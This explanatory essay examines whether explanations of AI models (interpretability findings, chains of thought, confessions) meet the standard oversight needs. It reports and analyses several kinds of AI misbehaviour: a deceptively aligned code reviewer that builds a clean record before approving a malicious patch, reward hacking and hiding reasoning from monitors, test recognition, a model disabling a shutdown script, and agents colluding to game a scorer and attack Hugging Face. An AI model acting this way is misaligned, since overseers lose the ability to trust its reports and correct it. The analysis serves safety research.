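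Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging because large models perform many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are far simpler than language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

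The counts overstate the disagreement that matters to an overseer, because the researchers treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Where the algorithm runs matters to someone who wants to edit the network, but not to someone who only wants to know which patches it will approve.

### False models that work

Méloux and colleagues discuss the argument that an explanation doesn't need to be unique, or even true, if it lets people predict and control a system. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics treat different quantities as fundamental but make identical predictions, so a physicist can use either one to calculate the path of a ball.

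The same issue arose in interpretability research when critics of one search method argued that its swaps could activate a dormant pathway, a route through the network that plays no part in its normal operation. The resulting explanation would misrepresent how the network works. The method's defenders replied that it still lets people predict and control the network's behaviour. According to Méloux and colleagues, clarifying the explanation's purpose settles the dispute.

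Newtonian mechanics is a stronger example because it is false. It treats time as the same for every observer, which relativity contradicts, yet engineers use it to design bridges and aircraft. Scientists also simplify on purpose, for example by assuming a surface has no friction. Philosophers call this idealization. An idealized explanation can help people understand more than an exact one they can't follow, and someone could defend simple explanations of AI models on the same grounds.

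Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a reason to take this defence seriously. They imagine a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one pair of inputs, where it gives the wrong answer. An exact account would build the exception into the algorithm. A simpler account that leaves the exception out is less accurate, but it lets us say that the network made a mistake, and it may be more useful for prediction.

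A false model can even predict better than a true one. Suppose an outcome depends strongly on one factor and weakly on a second, whose true effect is 0.1, and that with little data a statistician's estimate of the second effect is typically off by 0.3. Including the second factor then adds about 0.3² = 0.09 to the squared error of a typical prediction, while leaving it out adds only 0.1² = 0.01. The model without the second factor is false but predicts better, and someone who took it as an explanation would wrongly conclude that changing that factor does nothing.

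An idealization is safe when people know its limits and stay within them. For example, the error in Newton's formula for momentum at a speed v is roughly v²/2c² of the total, where c is the speed of light. For an airliner, that is less than one part in a trillion, but at half the speed of light, the true momentum is about 15% greater than the formula gives. An engineer can calculate the error in advance from the speed, which she already measures.

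The false explanation of the code reviewer has no such safeguard. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 60% because of the account marks, which it doesn't mention, so an overseer who believed it would have no reason to check them.

People can know an explanation's limits without having a better theory. Engineers safely relied on Newton's laws for two centuries before relativity because they applied them to the kinds of objects and speeds on which the laws had been tested. An overseer could similarly record which inputs she tested an explanation on and refuse to rely on it elsewhere. "Tested only on patches written by people" is a crude limit, but it would have kept her from relying on the explanation for the AI agents' patches.

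However, crude limits don't always work. If the company had given trusted accounts to careless new employees, the patches would still have come from people, and the explanation would have failed in the same way. The exact limit is that the explanation holds as long as trusted accounts submit only passing patches and other accounts submit only failing ones, but nobody could state this limit without already suspecting that the accounts mattered.

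### Do prediction and faithfulness converge?

An explanation that kept predicting correctly whatever anyone did to the model would have no limits to worry about. There is a good argument that it would also be faithful. Suppose the explanation is an algorithm whose variables correspond to parts of the network. Geiger and colleagues express the requirement as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network's internals, and ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm. Run gives the state that results from running the network or the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. The equation means that changing the network and then translating the result gives the same state as making the matching change to the algorithm.

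If this holds for every input and every such change, the algorithm correctly predicts what would happen in every case it covers. The explanation is then faithful at its own level of detail, because a mistake about which variable affects which would lead to a wrong prediction for some change. For the code reviewer, "it approves patches from trusted accounts" could meet this standard without describing how the network reads the account mark. The explanation "it approves patches that pass the tests" does not meet it, because changing the stored test result leaves the verdict unchanged.

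*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if researchers allow the translation τ to be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. Roughly, the network's activations preserve enough information about the input for a powerful translation to compute what the algorithm would do, and then to find activations that produce that output. The translation then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

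The paper also tested this in practice, on tasks such as completing "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. The researchers matched a simple algorithm for this task to untrained language models, which couldn't do the task. With a complex translation between the two, the match passed 100% of the swap tests. A perfect score on these tests therefore doesn't show that an explanation is useful.

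Restricting researchers to simple translations avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store information in a simple way. The paper offers some support for preferring simple translations, since simpler ones became sufficient for a perfect or nearly perfect match as training progressed. A translation's simplicity may therefore be evidence that the algorithm describes something the network learned, although the paper identifies no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

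Geiger and colleagues accept the proof but draw a different conclusion. They would say that a network implements an algorithm even if the translation is very complex, because the translation still gives people a way to control the network. But they don't think every such claim explains much. A good explanation should also help predict what the system does in new circumstances.

Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, such as two matching shapes and two matching faces. If she does this by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad. They also cite evidence that finding an algorithm's variables inside a language model, using only simple translations, helps researchers predict the model's answers to altered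 versions of a task. So even on their view, researchers need to test an explanation on new inputs as well as with swaps.

Nobody can test every input and every change. With 1,000 patches, there are 999,000 ways to copy a single variable from one patch into another, and the number of possible patches is practically unlimited. Researchers also rarely find an explanation that matches the model perfectly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that strict causal abstraction is all-or-nothing, which makes partial explanations hard to assess. Approximate versions exist, but an explanation that passes 95% of swap tests might still fail on the cases that matter.

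Researchers also often study a more readable stand-in instead of the network itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the stand-in may contain mechanisms that the original network lacks. If researchers find no mechanism for deception in the stand-in, they may have missed one there, and the original may still contain one. The review suggests using swap tests to check whether the two work in the same way.

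Geiger and colleagues note that people usually want to know how a system will behave after further training, and on tasks that nobody has defined precisely. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the code reviewer could become outdated if developers retrained the model on the AI agents' patches. The new version might start to check the code, or it might learn to rely on some other mark. To predict which, the overseer would need to understand how the model learns as well as how it currently decides.

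## What happens when explanations are trained to pass a test?

Training a model's explanations to pass a test improves their scores on that test, but it makes them more faithful only if the test can distinguish a true explanation from a false one that sounds as good or predicts as well. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found large gains from some kinds of training, but the gains often shrank on kinds of cases not used in training.

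### Approval as the reward

Training for approval rewards the explanation that people like best. Preference training makes evaluators accept more wrong answers even on tasks they can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, uses a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault to explore what happens when people can't check.

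An AI system protects the diamond by operating the vault's machinery. It considers many plans, uses a predictor to work out what the camera would show after each, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture. The predictor has to account for the tampering to get the video right, so it has the information people want, but the video doesn't show it.

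The designers add a reporter, a part of the model that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. This training could produce either a direct translator, which converts what the predictor has computed into human terms, or a human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video.

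| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty room | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters are right in the first two cases, so they earn the same reward wherever people can check. Adding the third case to the training data would favour the human simulator, because people would label it "yes". An overseer could expose the code reviewer's false explanation with one well-chosen patch, since anyone can see the verdict, but in the vault nobody knows the right answer to the question that would expose the human simulator.

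### Why more data doesn't separate the reporters

Christiano and colleagues try to construct training data that the human simulator would get wrong, then look for a bad reporter that would still fit that data.

They first suppose that a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and labels the result. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, the operator might exploit one that the observers didn't consider. A reporter that copies the observers would then lose reward, but one that simulates a more careful person, who checks all 100 weaknesses, would not. This second reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics no human knows.

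AI assistants could teach people more science, so that they understood more of the system's plans. But a predictor learns by adjusting its weights to fit data, which may take fewer resources than gaining knowledge through research that people can follow. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. The predictor's weights could then always contain some knowledge that people lacked.

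People could also try to adopt the predictor's own model of the world. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief", so people would again need a translator. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of finding the right correspondence "ontology identification".

### Proposed remedies and objections

If developers can't tell the reporters apart by their answers, they could penalise something about how a reporter works. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a 2022 contest drew 197 proposals for solving the problem, and the centre awarded $274,000. The table lists some of the main ideas from the report and the contest, with a case where each would fail.

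| Remedy | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise complex reporters | A simulator has to contain a whole model of a person | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complex than modelling a person |
| Penalise slow reporters | A translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating a person's reasoning may be quick |
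| Penalise reporters that use the predictor's late results | A translator doesn't need the finished video | Once a thief has faked the camera, what people will believe is settled before the theft is |
| Reward answers that help a second AI system | True answers carry useful information | A reporter can hide information in its wording, or in answers nobody can check |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | The true state of the vault usually changes gradually | A small change in the predictor's activations, like adding the word "not", can stand for a large change in the world |

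The centre awarded prizes to proposals that overcame every counterexample it had listed so far, then described new counterexamples that defeated those proposals. Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about limiting computing time, because it might be possible to find training questions on which translation is much faster.

One objection is that this standard is too strict, because it rejects a remedy that fails in even one conceivable case, however artificial. In practice, honest answers on easy questions might lead to honest answers on hard ones, which Christiano and colleagues find plausible at first sight. They focus on the worst case because a method that works for today's systems could quickly fail as systems become more capable, leaving little time to replace it. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case is possible.

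Another objection, from the LessWrong forum post *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge*, is that reward reinforces particular circuits inside a model, so an imperfect judge of honesty won't necessarily produce a reporter that exploits the judge's mistakes. This is a fair point against the claim that training must produce the human simulator. But Christiano and colleagues claim only that nobody knows which reporter training would produce, and an overseer who can't tell the two apart still has that problem.

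Researchers have since tested less ambitious versions of the idea. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) used probes to look for patterns in a model's activations that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false. These probes don't need the model to report honestly, but researchers still have to train them on questions with known answers.

### Prediction as the reward

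Training for predictive usefulness rewards an explanation that lets an observer predict what the model does. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied this to chains of thought. Their main experiments used cues such as the user's own opinion or a leaked answer key:

1. The model answers a question with the cue and again without it.
2. Another language model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the chain of thought and the answer. It predicts the model's answer to the question without the cue.
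3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its chain of thought to state the cue's influence. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the helpful chains of thought more likely and the unhelpful ones less likely.

The reward discourages the model from hiding that it followed a cue, but not from following it. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her without mentioning her opinion. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match her view.

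To score the chains of thought, Hase and Potts combine the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects (recall) with the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate))

A simulator that flagged every answer would have perfect recall but a G-mean of 0. On a set of logic questions, training raised recall from 12% to 87% while the false alarm rate stayed below 3%, so the model hadn't just learned to attribute its answers to every cue.

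| What was new in the test | Model | Change in G-mean |
|---|---|---|
| Only the questions | gpt-oss-120b | Up 31 to 48 points |
| The cues | Qwen3-235B | 35% to 70% |
| The subject, such as medicine or ethics | gpt-oss-20b | Up 28 to 47 points |
| The direction, with cues arguing against an answer | Qwen3-235B | 53% to 57% |

The gain carried over to new cues and subjects, but hardly at all to cues against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt marking one option as incorrect. This suggests that the model learned to report a particular kind of influence, not to describe its reasons in general.

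Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied questions, made for example by inverting the original or asking about something else. They kept only questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator had to rely on the model's reasoning. For the code reviewer, this would select failing patches from trusted accounts, where the false explanation leads to wrong predictions. The training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its chain of thought. Skill at one kind of question didn't transfer to the other, and Hase and Potts conclude that such training may need a wide variety of data.

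Mayne and colleagues suggest using normalized simulatability gain as a training reward, though they did not test this. The choice of inputs would matter even more in training than in evaluation. If the inputs came from the code reviewer's past record, the false explanation would get almost as much reward as the true one, so even a small extra reward for sounding sensible could give the false explanation the higher total.

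### Findings from inside the model as the reward

Natural language autoencoder training rewards descriptions from which another model can reconstruct an activation. Developers can instead reward answers that match the results of experiments on a model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models, called explainers, to answer questions about an unchanged target model. The questions were of three kinds:

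- What kind of input activates a given direction in the target's activations? If it responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris, the answer might be "city names".
- How would the output change if a researcher swapped in activations from a different input?
- If a researcher removed part of the input, such as a hint, would the answer change, and to what?

The researchers ran the experiments to find the right answers, then trained the explainers on tens of thousands of those answers. The table shows how often an explainer's answer about Qwen3-8B was exactly right.

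| Explainer | Swapped activations | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, the model predicted that removing a hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, but removing it changed the answer in about half. Training largely corrected this. A model also learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, which Li, Guo and colleagues take as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own computation.

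They used a different target, Llama 3.1 8B, to test whether training the explainer on individual directions that an automatic method had picked out as meaningful also improved its descriptions of whole activations. The trained explainer's descriptions predicted the activity of new individual directions with a score of 45.1, compared with 36.4 for the best of five attempts by the untrained model. For whole activations, the scores were 49.7 and 43.3. The gain carried over, although the explanations were still far from perfect predictors.

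This training is more likely to improve faithfulness than training for approval or prediction, because some of the answers come from experiments inside the model. But the explainers can learn only what those experiments reveal. The labels for the individual directions were noisy enough that the trained explainer's descriptions scored slightly higher than the labels. The researchers also trained a separate explainer for each kind of question, so the results don't show that a model that can predict the effect of removing a hint could also explain why it rejected a loan. Li, Guo and colleagues recommend checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

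### Admissions as the reward

Developers can also reward a model for admitting its faults. In OpenAI's *Training LLMs for honesty via confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model write a second output after its answer, reporting whether it had followed its instructions. A language model graded this confession only for accuracy, and the grade did not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that had cheated could therefore earn a reward for reporting itself and still keep what it gained by cheating. Willison (2026) quotes some of the researchers comparing the method to an "anonymous tip line".

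The researchers tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking, in situations that differed from the training. The model already confessed quite well without training, and confessed somewhat more often after it. In one experiment, a model learned to trick a weak grader about the number of words in each line of its answer. Over time, the grader caught fewer of the model's wrong answers, down from about half, but the model came to confess to all of them. The researchers did not repeat the experiment without confession training, so the experiment doesn't show how much the training contributed.

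It is also unclear whether the training made the model more honest. The researchers looked for deliberate omissions in its confessions and found none before or after training, so there may have been little dishonesty to correct. The grader tended to score longer confessions higher, and on some tests the model confessed slightly more often after training to things it hadn't done. The model may therefore have mainly become more thorough, which is useful but different from overcoming a reason to lie.

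A related study at Anthropic gives better evidence that honesty can carry over to new settings. Training models to report their own deception raised their average honesty from 27% to 52% across five settings outside the training data, including three that used models trained to lie. But giving models an output reserved for honest answers worked no better than general honesty training. In another team's experiment, training a model to report on itself had almost no effect on its results in later tests if the model had not been dishonest in the training cases.

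Developers therefore need examples of dishonesty that they can recognise and correct. If the grader can't tell that a model cheated, it will score the model's false denial as honest, just as people in the vault would reward the human simulator.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Training a model's reasoning text against a monitor can make the text look harmless without changing the behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought for this reason. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks well-behaved, a model that misbehaves can score higher by leaving out the incriminating parts, and overseers would lose the evidence they use to catch it.

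Developers sometimes accidentally let graders see a model's chain of thought during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's discovery that this had happened in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that the exposure hadn't damaged monitorability.

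Counterfactual simulation training conflicts with this policy because it works by changing the chain of thought. It rewards the model for disclosing an influence, whereas an ordinary grader may reward it for hiding one. But the simulator can check the disclosure only by predicting the model's answer to another question. If the reasoning text led to correct predictions but left out something that didn't affect those answers, the training would not correct the omission. Confessions avoid part of this problem because the grader rewards a separate output, not the chain of thought.

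### When a model gains from being misunderstood

The human simulator gives false answers because they scored as well as true ones in training, not because it has anything to gain. A strategic model is a harder case. Christiano and colleagues describe the possibility of a deceptively aligned model, which does what its developers reward during training but seeks power once deployed. Such a model would have a reason to build a convincing record of accurate explanations.

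Suppose a strategic model that reviews code has the goal of getting one malicious patch approved. Its explanation is that it approves patches that pass their software tests, and it does so for 1,000 patches. It would also pass counterfactual tests of this explanation, as long as it identified them as tests. It then approves the malicious patch, even though the patch fails its software tests.

An overseer might start with an 80% chance that the explanation is accurate, a 15% chance that it is accidentally wrong on 2% of patches, and a 5% chance that the model is strategic. After 1,000 correct predictions in a row, she can rule out accidental error, because an explanation with that error rate would have only about a two in a billion chance of producing such a record. But an honest model and a strategic one would both produce it. Her confidence that the explanation is accurate therefore rises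 to about 94%, and her estimate that the model is strategic rises from 5% to nearly 6%. Another 1,000 correct predictions would not change either figure.

The calculation assumes that the model can tell when the stakes are real. If it couldn't, it would also have to misbehave in some of the tests, and a good record would be stronger evidence. But the output of OpenAI's models already includes suspicions of being evaluated much more often in tests than in real coding sessions. Li, Guo and colleagues also warn that a better understanding of its own workings and situation could make a model more capable of deception, including behaving one way in evaluations and another in use. As models get better at distinguishing tests from real use, a good record becomes weaker evidence.

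## Which standard does oversight of AI-assisted development need?

The standard an overseer needs depends on what she can check without the explanation and how serious a mistake would be. A plausible explanation is enough if she is about to test it anyway and would lose only an afternoon if the test failed. If nobody can test the claim before she acts on it and a mistake would be serious, she needs a faithful explanation. Most oversight of AI development falls between these cases.

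AI systems now do much of this development. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and the second relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An overseer may therefore have to judge one AI system's explanation of a change to a second system, using tests that a third helped write.

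### Judging explanations by results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in December 2025 that researchers should judge their tools by results. The team had given up trying to work out completely how neural networks compute their outputs. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future systems and looks for a measurable task on today's models, called a proxy task, that can stand in for it. The team trusts an explanation or tool if it helps with that task. A proxy task is good if success on it would make researchers more confident about the original problem.

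The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. The researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the measured rate rose to about 8%.

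The researchers' explanation was that the model behaved well partly because it knew it was being tested. This was crude, but it predicted what would happen after the subtraction and gave Anthropic a good reason to distrust the 0%. The researchers did not need to trace how the model recognised a test or how that affected its choices.

A rival explanation also predicts a rise in bad behaviour. The direction might have contained some misaligned concepts, so that subtracting it caused bad behaviour the model would never have shown in use. The DeepMind team raises this possibility but doubts that it happened here. Still, the rise to 8% doesn't rule it out, just as a record of ordinary patches could not reveal what the code reviewer relied on.

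The team also describes its own failure with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features that people can try to interpret. It spent much of 2024 on these tools and measured progress by how closely the features reproduced the activations, but nobody knew what a smaller error meant in practice. When the team finally tried a practical task, it expected classifiers built from the features to handle new kinds of input better, but they mostly did not. The tools were still good at finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

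### What the critics say

Critics doubt that a proxy task will remain a good proxy as models change. Success on the task may stop meaning success on the problem, and researchers couldn't tell from the score. The DeepMind team itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying. It would score very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss a model that deceives people without writing any down. The team advises researchers to keep trying to break their own proxies, but one critic objects that it does not explain when or how to do this, or who should do it.

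Another critic argues that researchers will lose understanding if studies of a model's internals must outperform methods that take fewer resources on a chosen result. These studies take a lot of resources and can teach researchers something about the model without improving that result, so only the projects that outperform the other methods will survive, whatever the rest revealed. The critic cites natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions may help an auditor even though nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which claim.

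Another objection is that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and a researcher who has to show results within weeks may never begin on a theory of that kind. The team agrees that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that part of the field should pursue it, but thinks researchers already do more of it than its value justifies because they enjoy it.

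The worry about proxies matters most to an overseer. The DeepMind method suits questions she can answer soon after asking, such as whether a fix worked. It helps less with predicting whether a future model will behave well when it no longer expects anyone to check, since no result on today's models settles that. The team accepts that researchers can rarely study such questions directly, but argues that partial feedback is better than none. That is true, but an overseer who has only partial feedback should not act as if she had more.

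### Reasoning that nobody writes down

After a July 2026 workshop on monitoring chains of thought, Potts described two ways a reader could miss a dangerous computation. A model could complete it before writing anything, or carry it out while writing text that doesn't describe it. Some participants hoped to make models put all their reasoning into words, and some even wanted to ban designs that let models reason at length without text. Potts replied that the text can never contain everything, because a model performs a rich computation when it processes its input and another for each piece of text it writes. He concluded that overseers will need ways to read models' internal states.

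Potts, an interpretability researcher, admits that his conclusion suits his field, and he has little confidence that the existing tools will be enough. The evidence so far justifies his caution, since descriptions of activations did no better than a reader of the transcript at predicting how a changed prompt would affect a model. In August 2025, Potts wrote that he still had no success story for interpretability in safety. He gave the example of GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later training and the system prompt. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, published later that year, is a fair candidate for the success story he wanted.

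Potts and the DeepMind team disagree less than they seem to, because the team uses model internals whenever they help. They differ over how to prepare for written reasoning becoming less informative. If the decline is gradual and developers keep measuring it, they can switch to other methods when their tests show the need. If it is sudden, or the tests miss it, the replacement must already exist. OpenAI's reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor show that developers can detect some of the decline, but also that it has begun before anyone has a replacement of similar quality, which favours Potts's advice to invest now.

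### Six tasks

The table lists six tasks in AI-assisted development. The third column shows whether the overseer can detect a wrong explanation without relying on it.

| Task | Claim the overseer relies on | Independent check | Cost of an error | Standard needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming hypotheses | This idea is worth testing | The experiment itself | A wasted experiment | Plausibility |
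| Debugging | Changing this will fix the fault | Applying the fix and trying new cases | Lost time, or a fault that returns in another form | Predictive usefulness, for changes to the system |
| Watching agents at work | The monitor will notice forbidden behaviour | Planted violations and records of actions | From trivial to severe | Predictive usefulness, as a measured detection rate |
| Approving an AI-designed change to code or training | The change is safe for the reason given | Good for most code, partial for training | Can spread to later models | Predictive usefulness under strict conditions, otherwise faithfulness |
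| Deciding on release | The model will stay safe where nobody has tested it | Little before release | High and hard to reverse | Faithfulness for whatever tests can't cover |
| Finding out why an incident happened | This caused it | Reruns without the suspected cause, where possible | The wrong remedy, and a repeat | Faithfulness |

### Hypotheses and debugging

An explanation that only suggests where to look can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose a team can run 20 experiments a week. One tool suggests 20 ideas, of which one in ten is right, and another suggests three, of which one in three is right. The less accurate tool leads to two discoveries a week and the more accurate one to only one. Anthropic used its activation descriptions in roughly this way. Their repeated mentions of Russian led it to suspect faulty training data, and it then found the faulty examples.

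Even when suggestions are easy to test, the team can miss explanations that the tool never suggests. If the tool tends to explain bad behaviour by human-like motives, the team may test twenty motives a week and never look at the data. Plausibility is a sufficient standard for each suggestion, but the team should therefore take suggestions from more than one source.

In debugging, the overseer relies on a prediction about what a change will do. For example, the DeepMind team studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer and had been told that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like resistance to human control. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team changed the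 prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

The chain of thought did not need to be faithful here, because it was only the source of a guess that the changed prompt then tested. Another research group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The explanation was good for Gemini in this setting, but a developer who applied it to another company's model would have been relying on it where nobody had tested it.

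### Watching agents at work

In monitoring, the overseer only needs an explanation to reveal the behaviour she is looking for. Help Net Security describes the system that OpenAI expanded in August 2026:

1. Classifiers read the model's activations at every piece of text it produces and flag possible problems.
2. Automated investigators examine the flagged activity, including the agent's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events.
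3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing.
4. Staff receive likely violations of critical security limits, and should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. The classifiers give a score but no reason. Reasons matter only when an investigator has to decide whether an alarm is genuine, and they can mislead, as GPT-6.2 Astra's higher miss rate with the full chain of thought suggests. Developers should therefore measure how many planted violations their investigators catch with and without the reasoning text, rather than assume that the text helps.

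Planted violations cover only the failures that somebody has thought of. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that when staff began using a model that could work on a task for a long time, it failed in new ways that the tests before internal release had not captured. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in use, and concludes that tests are most useful when they match the kind and length of work that models do in practice. A detection rate measured on ten-minute tasks is therefore weak evidence about an agent that works for two days.

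### Deciding on release

Release decisions depend on claims about situations that nobody has tested. Developers increasingly want to set out these claims in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. Anthropic has adopted a definition from the UK government's AI institute that requires the argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. Anthropic adds that it should be possible to check the argument.

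An argument can be compelling and comprehensible just because it is plausible, but some claims also need evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a case for releasing a coding agent rests on three claims. The first is that the agent refuses to write malicious software, which the developer can test directly. The second is that monitors catch 95% of misuse, which the developer can measure, at least for known kinds. The third is that the agent behaved well in tests because it has learned not to deceive people, and not because it recognised the tests. More tests of the same kind can't support this third claim, because both explanations predict a perfect score. The developer needs evidence of faithfulness, meaning evidence about why the model behaved as it did. Anthropic's subtraction experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is an early example of how to get such evidence.

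A safety case requires the developer to identify the claims that no test can support and hold those to the stricter standard of faithfulness. Predictive evidence can support the other claims, so no one has to understand the whole model.

OpenAI published guidelines for structured safety documentation in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce this documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration because models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

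The procedure includes a safeguard against arguments that are merely convincing. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account of the guidelines, another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument, and a new problem that could invalidate it triggers a plan to pause all affected runs.

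The dissenting report is probably the most valuable part. Its author has a reason to look for the failing patch from the trusted account, which someone convinced by the original explanation wouldn't think to do. But the report is much less valuable if the same AI model drafts both the safety case and the dissent, since it may miss the same flaws both times.

More also depends on explanations as a model approaches release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on isolated computing environments and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, its alignment and the controls built into the product matter more. An unfaithful explanation of why a model is safe could do much more damage once millions of people use the model than while it has no internet access.

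OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a predictive standard for the decision itself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass an agreed level of capability. At the first such level, the criteria would focus on monitorability, which developers can measure. But monitorability would not show whether a model is safe for the reasons its developer gives, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. Altman and Brockman also argue that people could lose control even of a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. If they are right, monitorability alone can't be enough at the higher levels.

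### Why an incident happened

After an incident, the overseer wants to know its cause, because a wrong answer leads to the wrong remedy. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills found a way to exchange messages, although the company had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' reasoning, messages and actions to find out why. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

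They concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This is a claim about motive, so it needs a faithful account and not just a predictive one. Several pieces of evidence support it:

- The agents' private reasoning agreed with the messages they sent one another.
- Before the attack, they had spent most of their joint effort on ways to fool the scorer.
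- They already had a way to produce matching answers, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them.
- They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. That mistake explains a great deal of effort that would otherwise have been pointless.

The agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined it because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. A model that was writing its reasoning to impress a reader would be unlikely to include these admissions.

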